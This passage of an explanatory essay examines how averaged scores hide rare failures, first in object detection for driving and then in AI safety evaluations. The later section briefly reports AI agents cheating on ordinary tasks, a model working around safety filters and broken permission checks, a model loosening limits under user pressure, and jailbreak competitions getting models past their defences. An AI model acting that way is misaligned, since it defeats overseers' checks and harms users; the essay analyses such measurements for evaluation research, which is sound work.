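The LVIS team estimates that about two points of the overall fall come from a change in the mix of classes. Larger sets contain more rare classes, which made up 15% of the classes in 5,000 images and 28% in 20,000. Scores also fall within each group, and the team found the same effect when they held the class fixed, both in simulations and for toasters, cats and dining tables in COCO.

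Chance can inflate AP when a class has few examples. Suppose a useless detector ranks ten boxes at random and one of them contains a real stroller. AP is then 1 divided by the stroller's rank, so first place gives 1.0, second place 0.5 and last place 0.1. Lucky rankings raise AP more than unlucky ones lower it, and the average over all ten places is 0.29. If the same useless detector randomly ranks 1,000 boxes, 100 of which contain strollers, its AP is close to 0.1 because luck mostly cancels out.

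Scores from test sets of different sizes therefore aren't comparable, especially for rare classes. The scores that recent papers report on the 5,000-image LVIS minival are probably higher than the same detectors would get on the full set of 20,000. Rankings may be more reliable, since three detectors that the LVIS team compared kept the same order on both sets.

### Borrowing strength from other slices

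If a slice has too few cases of its own, the results on other slices can help to estimate its score. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme scores towards a value predicted from all the slices together:

estimate = w × slice's own score + (1 − w) × predicted score

w = σ² ÷ (σ² + d)

Here σ² is the variance of the true scores around their predicted values, and d is the sampling variance of the slice's own score. The formula comes from the Fay–Herriot model of 1979, which estimated incomes in small places where a survey had reached few people.

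For the slice that scored 84% on 25 cases, the sampling variance is about 54 squared points. If the predicted score is 95% and true scores typically differ from their predictions by 4 points, then w = 16 ÷ (16 + 54) = 0.23 and the estimate is 92.5%. If the slice had scored 84% on 1,000 cases, w would be 0.92 and the estimate 84.9%.

*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed shrinkage methods for subgroups in clinical trials. Regulatory guidance also covers these methods. In tests of language models, *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) found that shrinkage estimates were more accurate on average than each slice's own score, even with 50 cases per slice.

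Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, add a second source of information, a cheap prediction of the result for every case, including those that nobody has graded. The prediction might be another AI model's rating of an answer, or the share of earlier models that got a question right. Their method, from September 2026, has four steps:

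1. Draw a random sample of cases from each slice and grade them.
2. Correct each slice's score for an unrepresentative sample. If the sampled questions were harder than the slice as a whole, according to the predictions, the score goes up.
3. Shrink each corrected score towards a value predicted from the slice's average difficulty. A further version also shares information among related slices, such as different kinds of mathematics problem.
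4. Compare several versions by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the sample and checks the estimates against it.

They tested the method on two datasets in which every result was already known, so they could measure its error exactly. The first contained answers from Microsoft's language model phi-4 to 9,324 questions in 34 task types. The second contained 68,371 chatbot responses, in 63 slices, that users had rated from 1 to 100. The method used a tenth of each dataset, which came to about 27 answers per task type in the first and about 108 responses per slice in the second.

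| Estimate from a 10% sample | Typical error, phi-4 accuracy (points) | Typical error, user ratings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Each slice's own average | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Best smoothed estimate | 5.9 | 1.5 |

On the phi-4 questions, doubling the sample cut the error of the plain averages from 8.2 points to 5.6, and smoothing helped almost as much. Most of the gain from smoothing came from the predictions. Shrinkage without them, and without grouping related tasks, lowered the error only to 8.0. For the user ratings, smoothing cut the average width of the 95% intervals from 15 points to 7 in the quarter of slices with the least precise averages.

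Smoothing can also hide a real failure. In the earlier example, the estimate rises from 84% to 92.5% whether the model had an unlucky result on the slice or really is 84% reliable there. Which is more likely depends on how well the predicted score fits the slice, and estimates for small slices rely on that score most. If earlier models also struggled with a type of task, the predicted score will be low and the weakness will remain visible. A weakness specific to the new model would not appear in the earlier models' results, and a few graded cases might not outweigh those results.

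The intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but Kawano and colleagues measured this as an average over slices. With 34 slices, a method could miss the true value of one slice every time, succeed 97% of the time on the others, and still average 94%. Their results also leave out flawless slices. They excluded a task type on which phi-4 made no errors, and they dropped a slice from any run in which all its sampled results agreed, because its estimated sampling variance was then zero. A variance of zero would make w equal to 1 in the formula above, so a slice with 25 clean trials would get no shrinkage and seem perfectly reliable. The 3/n limit is more informative for such a slice.

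### Collecting rare cases on purpose

Collecting more random data does not solve the problem by itself. LVIS annotators kept finding new rare classes as they labelled more images. Random collection is also slow. At the rate used to estimate 15,000 driving hours for police cars, recording 300 police cars would take about 160 hours of driving. A separate score for police cars at night would require recording 300 more at night.

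Targeted sampling is faster. A team can search its recordings for strollers, test many of those scenes, and weight the results when it calculates an overall figure. Suppose strollers appear in 0.1% of scenes, and the system fails in 10% of 500 random stroller scenes and 1% of 500 random other scenes. The unweighted failure rate is 5.5%, but the rate for all driving is

0.001 × 10% + 0.999 × 1% = 1.0%

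The weights are right only if the team knows how likely each scene was to enter the test. Kawano and colleagues used the chatbot ratings to draw samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The estimates were too low, and larger samples only narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

Deployed systems produce many samples of this kind because people tend to review cases that caused a complaint or an alarm. The opposite bias arises if a team uses the detector under test to search for strollers, because the search will skip the strollers that the detector misses. A separate detector or a written log of each drive would be a better way to find them, though either may have gaps.

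A targeted test set can also raise AP artificially. In an experiment on COCO, the LVIS team kept all the images containing each class and varied the number of images without it from 50 to 5,000. AP was about two points lower with 5,000 such images than with 50, because the detector had more opportunities for false alarms. A set with many strollers and few ordinary streets therefore makes precision look better than it would be on the road, but it does not distort the miss rate in this way.

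Synthetic cases are cheaper still. Software can insert a stroller into a recorded street, as VERIA does for training data, or simulate the whole scene, and engineers can use a child-sized dummy on a test track. These methods let engineers test situations too dangerous to stage with people and change one condition at a time. But zero misses in 3,000 simulated scenes would put the miss rate below 0.1% only for scenes from that simulator. It would not show how often the detector misses real strollers, which may be folded, covered in bags or half hidden behind a car. If the simulator has only 12 stroller designs, the test covers only those 12, however many scenes it generates.

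Evaluators can check a simulator's realism by recreating recorded real cases in it and comparing the detector's results on each real case and its simulated version. Close agreement would justify more trust in the simulated results, but the number of real cases limits how precisely evaluators can measure that agreement.

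## Alternatives to the plain average

More test cases make a class score more reliable, but mAP still gives equal weight to every object in a class, and then to every class. One remedy is to weight objects by danger, so that missing a cyclist in the car's path lowers the score more than missing one on the far side of a park. Another is to keep the class scores but combine them by a stricter rule, so that good results on cars can't make up for a class that fails. These remedies address different faults, so adopting one doesn't remove the need for the other.

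### Weighting objects by danger

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give every object a criticality between 0 and 1. It depends on three quantities:

- d, the object's current distance from the car
- r, the closest it will come if both keep their present speed and direction
- t, the time until it reaches that closest point

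The same curve turns each quantity into a score, which is 1 at zero and falls to 0 at a limit (D, R or T) that the user chooses:

κd = max(0, 1 − (d ÷ D)²)

κr = max(0, 1 − (r ÷ R)²)

κt = max(0, 1 − (t ÷ T)²)

The formula for overall criticality makes one high score enough:

κ = 1 − (1 − κd) × (1 − κr) × (1 − κt)

Suppose the limits are 30 metres for current distance, 20 metres for distance at the closest approach and 8 seconds for the time until then. A car 10 metres away that will pass within 2 metres in 2 seconds scores 0.89, 0.99 and 0.94, so its criticality is almost exactly 1. A car 24 metres away that is driving off scores 0.36 for current distance and zero for the other two, so its criticality is 0.36.

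Recall and precision then add up criticality instead of counting objects:

safety-weighted recall = sum of κ′ over objects found ÷ sum of κ over all real objects

reliability-weighted precision = sum of κ over objects found ÷ sum of κ′ over all predictions

Here κ comes from an object's true position and velocity, and κ′ from the detector's estimates. The software caps both results at 1. Critical Average Precision is the area under the curve that the two measures trace as the confidence threshold changes.

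A detector that finds only one of the two cars in the example has an ordinary recall of 0.50. Its safety-weighted recall is 1 ÷ 1.36 = 0.74 if it finds the approaching car and 0.36 ÷ 1.36 = 0.26 if it finds the receding one. A detector can also raise its safety-weighted recall by reporting objects as closer to the car it is mounted on than they are, but this lowers its precision.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi scored nine detectors on the cars in the nuScenes validation scenes, using 1,500 combinations of D, R and T. When a prediction within 4 metres of a car counted as a match, the new ranking differed from the AP ranking in 1,425 of them. With a limit of 0.5 metres, it differed in 567. In one of the combinations with the largest changes, the detector with the best AP fell to fourth place, but it had led by only 0.874 to 0.872 on AP and finished less than 0.01 behind the new leader. In the published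 examples, the changes are mostly among detectors that were already nearly tied, and the two camera-only detectors stayed at the bottom.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi advise choosing the limits to suit the intended use. That is sensible, but a company that sets its own limits can look for a combination that favours its detector. The model also uses only geometry, so cars driving straight past in the next lane can score highly for closest approach, and a child has the same criticality as a car in the same place moving at the same velocity.

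Weighting objects by danger does little to reveal failures on rare classes. In the earlier example, a detector found 95% of 10,000 cars and none of ten wheelchair users, for a pooled recall of 94.9%. Suppose each wheelchair user has a criticality of 1, while the found cars and the missed cars both average 0.3. Safety-weighted recall is then 2,850 ÷ 3,010 = 94.7%. The failure shows up only if someone calculates the weighted score separately for each class.

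### Measuring errors by the braking they require

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express the seriousness of an error in physical units. For a missed object moving at constant speed, the braking needed to avoid it is

deceleration = v² ÷ (2 × (distance − v × reaction time))

where v is the speed at which the gap is closing. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car approaching a stationary object at 54 km/h needs 4.4 m/s² if the object is 30 metres away and 2.5 m/s² if it is 50 metres away. Kaul and colleagues call a miss critical from 4 m/s². For a false alarm, they estimate how much speed the car would lose by braking for as long as the phantom object persists.

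The table shows their results for cars on nuScenes. Each error is one object, however many frames it lasts.

| System | Missed cars | Critical misses | False cars | Critical false cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii detector with AB3DMOT tracker | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 4,816 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 3,468 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 454 |

CenterPoint produces more false car detections than the Megvii system, but fewer critical ones. BEVFusion has by far the fewest false alarms and the most misses. Part of that contrast may come from using one confidence threshold for all three systems, since their confidence scores aren't calibrated alike.

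The method also overcounts critical misses because its filter for possible collisions has no information about lanes. About 90% of the missed cars it flagged as critical were outside the test car's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend the method for finding cases that deserve a closer look, but advise against using it to certify a system.

### Boxes that are too far away

IoU gives the same score to a box that places a truck two metres too close and one that places it two metres too far away. The first error may make the car brake early, while the second makes the planner treat part of the truck as free road. To distinguish them, *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) proposes requiring a predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the car and to be no farther away than the object.

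The later version of this measure is called Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC). Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, define it as

USC = coverage × distance ratio

Coverage is the share of the real box, as seen from the car, that the predicted box hides. The distance ratio compares the two boxes at the nearest point and at the outermost visible corners on the left and right. The software divides the true distance to each point by the predicted distance, caps each result at 1, and takes the geometric mean of the three.

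For example, if a truck is 20 metres straight ahead, a predicted box of the right size at 18 metres gets a full score of 1. The same box at 22 metres looks smaller, so it covers about 83% of the truck. Its distance ratio is 0.91, and its USC is 0.75.

Liao and colleagues compared several scores with how often a simulated car crashed. The strength of the correlation with the collision rate was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for both the nuScenes Detection Score and class-averaged USC, and 0.93 for the mean of those two. The mean probably does better because USC covers only objects that the detector has found, while the nuScenes score also reflects misses and false alarms. These correlations are more direct evidence than a changed ranking, but they come from simulation and from the designers of USC.

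USC can't replace an accuracy score. Liao and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a detector could satisfy their requirement by placing every box directly in front of the car, which would then never move. They also didn't require correct labels or give any class extra weight, because a car should avoid hitting anything. That makes sense for emergency braking, but not when the label should change how the car drives.

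### Deciding which pedestrians are critical

Projecting a straight path works better for cars than for pedestrians, who can stop or turn almost at once. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a measure for pedestrians and cyclists that allows for this. It classes a pedestrian as critical if the area they could reach at a fast walk of 2.8 metres per second, shifted slightly forwards, overlaps the area the car could reach. It also classes anyone on the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance as critical.

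The measure produces a yes-or-no label rather than a detector score, and an evaluator could use that label to decide which misses matter. On pedestrians in simulated accident scenes, it had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.45, compared with 0.61 and 0.28 for the best older rule. That is a clear improvement, but a safety score that counted only the people the measure flags would ignore 55% of the critical pedestrians.

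That percentage depends on the dataset's labels, which the team generated from older criticality rules and from similar estimates of where people could walk. Agreement with those labels is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with an independent judgement of danger. Gamerdinger and colleagues also trained a statistical model on the labels for all types of road user. It reached a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.94, but they chose its decision threshold on the test data, which tends to inflate the results.

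### Scores that use a planner

The measures described so far use fixed rules to estimate which errors matter. A planner-based score instead runs a planning program on the real objects and again on the detected ones, then compares the two plans. An error that leaves the plan unchanged does not affect the score.

The best-known score of this kind is planning KL-divergence (PKL), from Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They trained a neural network on more than 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds. For every future moment, the network assigns a probability to each position on a grid:

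PKL = sum, over future moments and positions, of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the probability of a position given the real objects, and q is its probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

Suppose the planner has only two options and, given the real objects, assigns 90% to stopping and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses a pedestrian ahead and the probabilities swap, PKL is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.76. If it misses a parked car across the street and the probabilities become 88% and 12%, PKL is 0.002.

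Philion and colleagues showed online workers pairs of flawed detections that PKL and the nuScenes score ranked in opposite order of danger. In 79% of 730 responses, the workers' choice matched PKL's ranking. Some workers' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task, and the workers' opinions are at best indirect evidence about crashes.

PKL and mAP give similar rankings across all official nuScenes submissions but often rank the best detectors differently. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) reports a rank correlation of 0.93 over all submissions but only 0.47 among those with an mAP above 0.45. PKL also improved at night, while detection got worse. One camera-only detector's mAP fell from 0.30 to 0.08, yet its PKL improved from 1.79 to 1.22. The paper suggests that planning is easier at night because fewer objects are around. PKL therefore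 depends on the difficulty of the scene as well as on the detector, so a test set full of quiet streets can produce a good score.

In *Object criticality for safer navigation*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) compared a lidar detector with a camera detector on ten nuScenes sequences. The lidar detector had the better AP, 0.45 to 0.32, but a far worse median PKL, 22.7 to 1.0. They explain that PKL also depends on an object's size, heading and speed, which AP leaves out. The lidar detector's mean PKL was 79. Guo and colleagues cite a mean of about 55 on the validation set for reporting no objects at all, so a planner can evidently do worse with bad information than with none.

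PKL measures how much a plan changes, not how dangerous the change is. Swerving into an empty lane may be a large but harmless change, while driving half a metre closer to a cyclist is a small change that could be fatal. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) criticises the assumption that larger changes are more dangerous, and proposes modelling how the planner values its options instead. In their 2024 experiment, Ceccarelli and Montecchi kept every nearby object that the lidar detector reported, even at low confidence. In one scene, this restored a bus that the detector had nearly missed. Median PKL still worsened from 22.7 to 27.3, because the extra false alarms changed many plans unnecessarily.

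Better detection can also lead to a worse decision. Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detectors at low and high image resolution and passed the results to braking and planning programs. They defined the value of the higher resolution as

decision value = loss with the cheap output − loss with the expensive output

where the loss penalises braking too little, braking without need and other poor decisions. With one braking program on nuScenes, the value differed from zero in only 273 of 3,376 frames. Across their main tests, between 34% and 62% of the changes that had any effect made the decision worse. In one frame, the higher resolution revealed a bus that the cheap version had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software misjudged its position and the car braked hard.

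These results also depend on the planner. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners the true positions of all objects within camera view. One handled 89.7% of the test events successfully and the other 56.8%, so the weaker planner would often fail even with perfect detection. A planner-based score therefore applies to the detector and planner together, and a different planner may produce a different ranking.

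*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) takes a simpler approach and calculates AP only for objects that matter to the plan. It leaves out occluded objects, though, so it could exclude a child about to step out from behind a parked car.

### Stricter ways to combine class scores

Even with perfect danger weights, a plain average over classes would let a good score for cars offset a bad one for strollers. Other averages allow less of this compensation. The two best known are

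geometric mean = (AP of class 1 × … × AP of class N)^(1/N)

harmonic mean = N ÷ (1 ÷ AP of class 1 + … + 1 ÷ AP of class N)

The geometric and harmonic means equal the plain mean when all classes score the same, and fall below it as the scores spread apart. The harmonic mean falls faster. The mean of the k worst classes and the minimum (the score of the worst class) are stricter still.

The table applies these rules to the class scores that Ma and colleagues published for CMT and for their late-fusion system.

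| Rule | CMT, ten standard classes | CMT, 18 classes | Late fusion, 18 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 70.3 | 44.4 | 57.0 |
| Geometric mean | 68.0 | 24.5 | 50.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 65.3 | 7.9 | 40.8 |
| Mean of the worst six | 61.3 | 4.8 | 28.3 |
| Minimum | 36.9 | 0.9 | 11.4 |

Across 18 classes, late fusion's plain mean is 28% higher than CMT's, while its harmonic mean is five times as high. The harmonic mean summarises the difference better because late fusion mainly improves on classes that CMT can hardly recognise.

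With the geometric mean, it is much harder for gains in other classes to offset a large loss in one. If late fusion's stroller score fell from 45.4 to 0.9, a gain of 2.6 points on each of the other 17 classes would restore the plain mean. Restoring the geometric mean would require a 26% improvement in each of those classes. This is impossible for cars, because their AP would have to rise from 88.5 to 111, and the maximum is 100.

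None of these rules helps when a benchmark has dropped or merged the failing classes. On the standard ten classes, even CMT's lowest class score is a respectable 36.9, for construction vehicles. Without any change to the detector, the minimum can fall when a class is split or rise when classes are merged. Ranking by the minimum would therefore give competitors a strong reason to argue about class definitions.

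Strict rules also magnify noise. If CMT's stroller score rose by one point, from 0.9 to 1.9, its plain mean would rise by 0.06 points, its geometric mean by 1.0 and its harmonic mean by 2.7, a third of its original value. A one-point change could easily be due to chance in a class with so few examples. The minimum of many noisy scores also tends to be too low.

Scores at or near zero cause the most trouble for the geometric and harmonic means. A single class at zero, which the nuScenes cut-off makes more likely, reduces both means to zero whatever the other 17 scores are. By either mean, DeepInteraction ranks below CMT because it scores zero on police officers, even though it scores far higher on strollers. An evaluator can add a small constant to every score to avoid zeros, but the ranking may then depend on the constant.

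The worst class may also matter little. Late fusion scores lowest on debris, so detecting more children would not raise its minimum. Averaging the worst six classes gives a steadier score that includes children, although any number of classes would be an arbitrary choice. This average also ignores improvements to classes outside those six, such as strollers for late fusion.

### Severity weights

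A severity-weighted mean states directly how much each class matters:

severity-weighted mean = sum of (weight × AP) ÷ sum of weights

If people, strollers and two-wheelers (including personal mobility devices) have a weight of 5 and everything else has a weight of 1, CMT scores 38.6. If children and strollers have a weight of 10 and everything else has a weight of 1, CMT scores 23.6. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong, but a developer would prefer the first because it gives a higher score.

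The choice of weights can also change which detector scores higher. CCF narrowly beats BEVFusion on the plain 18-class mean, but BEVFusion wins if each rare class counts more than about 2.4 times as much as each non-rare class.

People will disagree about such weights, but the plain mean also involves a judgement, because it gives the traffic cone class the same weight as the child class. Publishing the class scores along with the weights lets readers apply their own weights. It also helps to test a range of reasonable weights and report whether the ranking changes.

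A weighted mean still lets gains on one class offset losses on another, but the weights change how large the gain must be. If children have a weight of 10 and cars a weight of 1, a ten-point gain in average precision on cars offsets a one-point loss on children.

### Floors

A floor sets a minimum score for each class, and a system that falls below any of them fails, however good its average. A high score in one class therefore cannot make up for a score below the minimum in another. Pass-or-fail vehicle tests work the same way.

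With a floor of 30 AP for every class, CMT would fail on six of its 18 classes. Late fusion would fail on three (debris, police officers and emergency vehicles) and pass on children with 32.1. With a floor of 35, CMT would fail on eight classes and late fusion on four. A small change in the floor can therefore change whether a class passes, and so can chance when a score is close to the floor.

Each class can have its own floor, or minimum acceptable score, so an unimportant class with a low score doesn't determine the result, as it can when a report uses the minimum across classes. Regulators or engineers would still have to decide what score is acceptable for children, but not how many extra points on cars would make up for a lower one. They could also set a limit on something more meaningful than AP, such as the share of children within 30 metres that the detector misses at its operating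 threshold.

To show that a system meets a floor, testers need enough cases for the whole confidence interval to lie above it. If they accept the raw score alone, a bad system can pass a small test by luck.

Floors don't rank the systems that pass them, and a developer gains nothing by improving a class already above its floor. One solution is to rank the systems that pass by their mean score. Gains on cars could then offset losses on strollers only while the stroller score stayed above its floor.

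### Training for the worst group

Developers can also train a model to do well by a strict rule. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimised the average error of whichever group was doing worst:

training objective = minimise the largest of the groups' average errors

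Sagawa and colleagues tested networks on several tasks, one of which was to tell water birds from land birds. Most of the water birds in the training images appeared in front of water, so an ordinary network relied on the background and often failed on water birds shown on land. They judged the networks by worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any group of images.

The new objective alone made little difference, because large networks can fit every group in their training data almost perfectly and fail only on new examples. When the researchers also limited how closely the networks could fit the training data, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, and average accuracy stayed high.

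Later results on detectors differ on whether such gains lower average accuracy. In 2026, Liao and colleagues trained detectors with an objective that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car, which targets dangerous errors rather than a worst-performing group. The camera detector PGD improved on both measures, with mAP rising from 46.9 to 47.6 and the combined safety score from 64.2 to 65.4. In SparseDrive, a system that detects objects and plans a path, the same kind of training cut the collision rate of the planned paths by 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%, but lowered the nuScenes Detection Score from 52.4 to 51.5. A developer who selected models by the detection score would have rejected the version with fewer collisions.

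In the earlier experiments, changing how often pasted rare objects appeared in CenterPoint's training data improved results on rare classes but worsened them on common ones. FOMO-3D's outside training data improved rare classes with almost no loss on common ones. These results suggest that rebalancing the same data may shift errors from one class to another, while new information about the weak class can improve it without making the others worse.

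## Whether headline scores of AI systems hide failures in the same way

Developers of language models also sum up safety in averages. A chatbot's score typically covers many kinds of harmful request, and a single figure for all of them could hide a weakness just as mAP can hide a detector's failure on strollers. The argument that this happens in practice has four premises:

- Headline safety scores let good results offset bad ones.
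- Models do much worse in some areas than in others.
- The weak areas matter more than their weight in the score.
- People act on the headline.

The evidence is strong for the first two but weak for the last, and the comparison with object detection does not hold in several respects.

### What safety scores average

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on how the model did in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, includes a test of single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The result is

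harmless response rate = harmful prompts that the model did not help with ÷ all harmful prompts

The score is a pooled average because every prompt counts equally. The model scored 94.7% through the API, which software developers use, and 99.5% in the consumer app claude.ai, where Anthropic adds a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the conversation). A model that refused everything would score 100%, so Anthropic also reports how often this model refused harmless requests, which was 0% on the API and 0.3% in the app.

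The earlier model, Claude Opus 5, scored 96.3% on the API, 1.7 points higher. Anthropic attributes most of that gap to one policy area, illegal substances. If all 16 areas had the same number of prompts, the new model must have scored at least 13 points lower in that area, which few readers would guess from overall scores of 94.7% and 96.3%. The drop may be less alarming than it sounds, because Anthropic deliberately graded strictly. In one case the model declined to name a dose for injection but then explained how to inject more safely, and Anthropic counted such answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use.

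AILuminate, a chatbot benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sorts its prompts into 12 hazards, such as violent crime, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. It gives a chatbot an overall grade, from Poor to Excellent, and a grade for each hazard. How much an overall grade can hide depends on how it combines the hazards. Suppose a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to 1% of prompts on eleven hazards and 13% on the twelfth, with equally many prompts on each, for a pooled rate of 2%. A grade based on the pooled rate would hide most of the problem, but one based on the worst hazard would not. Under either rule, a reader who also sees the 12 hazard grades can spot the weak one.

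Some safety scores weight situations equally, as mAP weights classes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks by averaging the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. An agent that always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23 would get the same score as one that cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario. A company could keep the first agent away from the two situations where it cheats, but it would have nowhere safe to use the second. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 0.8%, could be cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and in none elsewhere.

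Two other kinds of average in Anthropic's card can hide even more. The first is an average of scores that can be negative, which means two failures can cancel each other. The card measures social bias with questions about age, race, gender, disability and other attributes. The bias score is positive if the model's errors lean towards stereotypes and negative if they lean away from them, and the model scored −0.9% on questions that supply enough information to answer. Scores of +10% on age and −10% on disability would average zero. This can't happen with mean AP, because AP can't go below zero and a bad class can at worst add nothing to the mean.

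A rate with a very large denominator can also hide failures. Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found that it worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Most completions presumably involved no such obstacle. If one in a thousand did, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that the model evaded 10% of the obstacles it met. Waymo's school-bus violations looked rare per mile for the same reason.

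### Twenty models in ten domains

Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, gave 20 commercial models the same 250 prompts, 25 in each of ten domains. The models' overall scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2% safe, but scores varied far more between domains. Averaged over the 20 models, 95.7% of answers to misinformation prompts were safe, compared with 24.3% of answers to prompts on privacy and impersonation.

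With ten domains, a failure of that size in one of them does lower the average. A model that scored 24% on privacy and 100% on the other nine would score 92.4% overall. A buyer might well accept that score for a customer-service chatbot that handles personal data.

The gap between the two domains may reflect the rules as much as the models. Contreras wrote a policy for each domain, and an AI rater judged each answer against it. The misinformation policy forbids affirming false claims. A typical prompt under a similar policy is a question about whether climate change is a hoax, which modern models have little trouble answering. The privacy policy forbids helping to impersonate anyone without "explicit, verifiable consent", and forbids any content falsely attributed to a real person. A chatbot can hardly verify consent, so under a literal reading even an obvious parody of a politician's speech,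 which many people would consider harmless, would fail.

Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing tool, and the paper presents the results as a reason to use such tools. A replication would therefore be useful, though Contreras did check the rater against human judgements on part of the data. The sample is also small. All 20 models answered the same 25 prompts, so the 24.3% figure depends on how hard those prompts happened to be. Chance alone can't explain a gap of 71 points, but the gap's exact size means little outside this test.

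### Single requests and long conversations

In Anthropic's card, results differ most clearly between single requests and long conversations. To test long conversations, Anthropic's in-house experts describe a user's aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout.

| Area | Single requests, API | Long conversations, API | Long conversations, claude.ai |
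|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Election integrity | 99.7% | 90% (±5) | 88% (±6) |

Suicide and self-harm is one of the model's better areas on single requests, where it scores well above its overall 94.7%. In long conversations about these topics on the API, it responded appropriately in only three in five. The 94.7% covers only single requests, so it excludes this weak result rather than averaging it with better ones, just as the nuScenes score excludes strollers.

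A conversation gives a model more chances to go wrong, but that explains only part of the drop. If the model handled every message as reliably as it handles single requests, it would get through ten messages without a fault 93% of the time, and that rate would fall to 60% only after about 73 messages. The simulated user's increasing pressure probably accounts for much of the rest. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes loosened a limit it had already set.

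The figure's margin of error is 14 points, which suggests a test of about 50 conversations if Anthropic used the standard formula. But all five Claude models in the card scored between 54% and 69% on the API, so an unlucky sample probably doesn't fully explain the result. The older Fable 5 scored 100% in the app, but Anthropic gives no margin for that score. If that test also had about 50 conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 6%.

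The failures also don't all amount to dangerous advice. The main weakness that Anthropic's experts describe is a tendency to agree that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions, in answers that discouraged it and pointed the user to human help. Anthropic considers this undesirable in any context, but it is very different from supplying a method. Readers can't tell from a pass rate of 60% how many failures were of each kind.

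The system prompt raised the self-harm score by 34 points and the child-safety score by 16, but made no clear difference to the election-integrity score. The benefit of a safeguard can therefore vary as much between areas as the model's own performance does. The app's scores are also a poor guide to a product built on the API unless its developer writes similar instructions, as Anthropic encourages developers to do.

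### Why a weak slice can matter more than its weight

An average describes a user whose requests have the same mix as the test. People who want to misuse a model can choose how they ask. Suppose a chatbot is harmless in 99% of cases in six languages and 60% in a seventh. Its average is 93.4%, but anyone with translation software can use the seventh language and face the 60%. For such a person the relevant figure is

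failure rate for a determined misuser = highest failure rate among the requests that serve the purpose

Misusers can choose the language, the wording and the number of attempts, but their aim decides the subject. An average over languages or phrasings is therefore a poor guide to misuse, because misusers can pick the ones where the model is weakest. They have less choice over subjects, since a fraudster gains nothing from a model's weakness on self-harm, so averaging over subjects is mainly a problem for other reasons.

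In tests of Fable 5.1's defences against hacking, outside testers ran ten sessions in which they avoided stating their goal and split the work into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four sessions produced a working attack, but in each case a weaker model supplied the crucial steps. No session produced one with Fable 5.1 alone, despite about 74 hours of testing and more than 6,500 requests. That is reassuring about the model, but a test that presents each harmful request openly would not cover this indirect approach.

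Persistence and skill vary as well. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to make AI models misbehave, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. But only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. The overall 2.8% rate hides this split. Competitors chasing prizes aren't typical users, but the successful minority is the group that matters for misuse.

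Vulnerable users may, through no choice of their own, use an AI system only for topics it handles poorly. For someone who talks to a chatbot mainly about suicidal thoughts, good answers about elections don't make up for bad answers about suicide.

Failures also differ in how much harm they can do. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four Chinese models on Chinese-language questions they had reworded or disguised to get past the models' defences. They counted unsafe answers in seven categories, and separately counted those that would be of practical use to someone with bad intentions. The table gives both counts as a share of all answers with a clear verdict, averaged over the four models.

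| Category | Unsafe | Unsafe and actionable |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 23.6% | 11.3% |
| Sexual and vulgar content | 23.0% | 11.7% |
| Violence and terrorism | 20.9% | 7.7% |
| Religious and cult-related content | 20.6% | 11.0% |
| Unethical content | 19.8% | 8.1% |
| Risks to minors | 18.6% | 12.1% |
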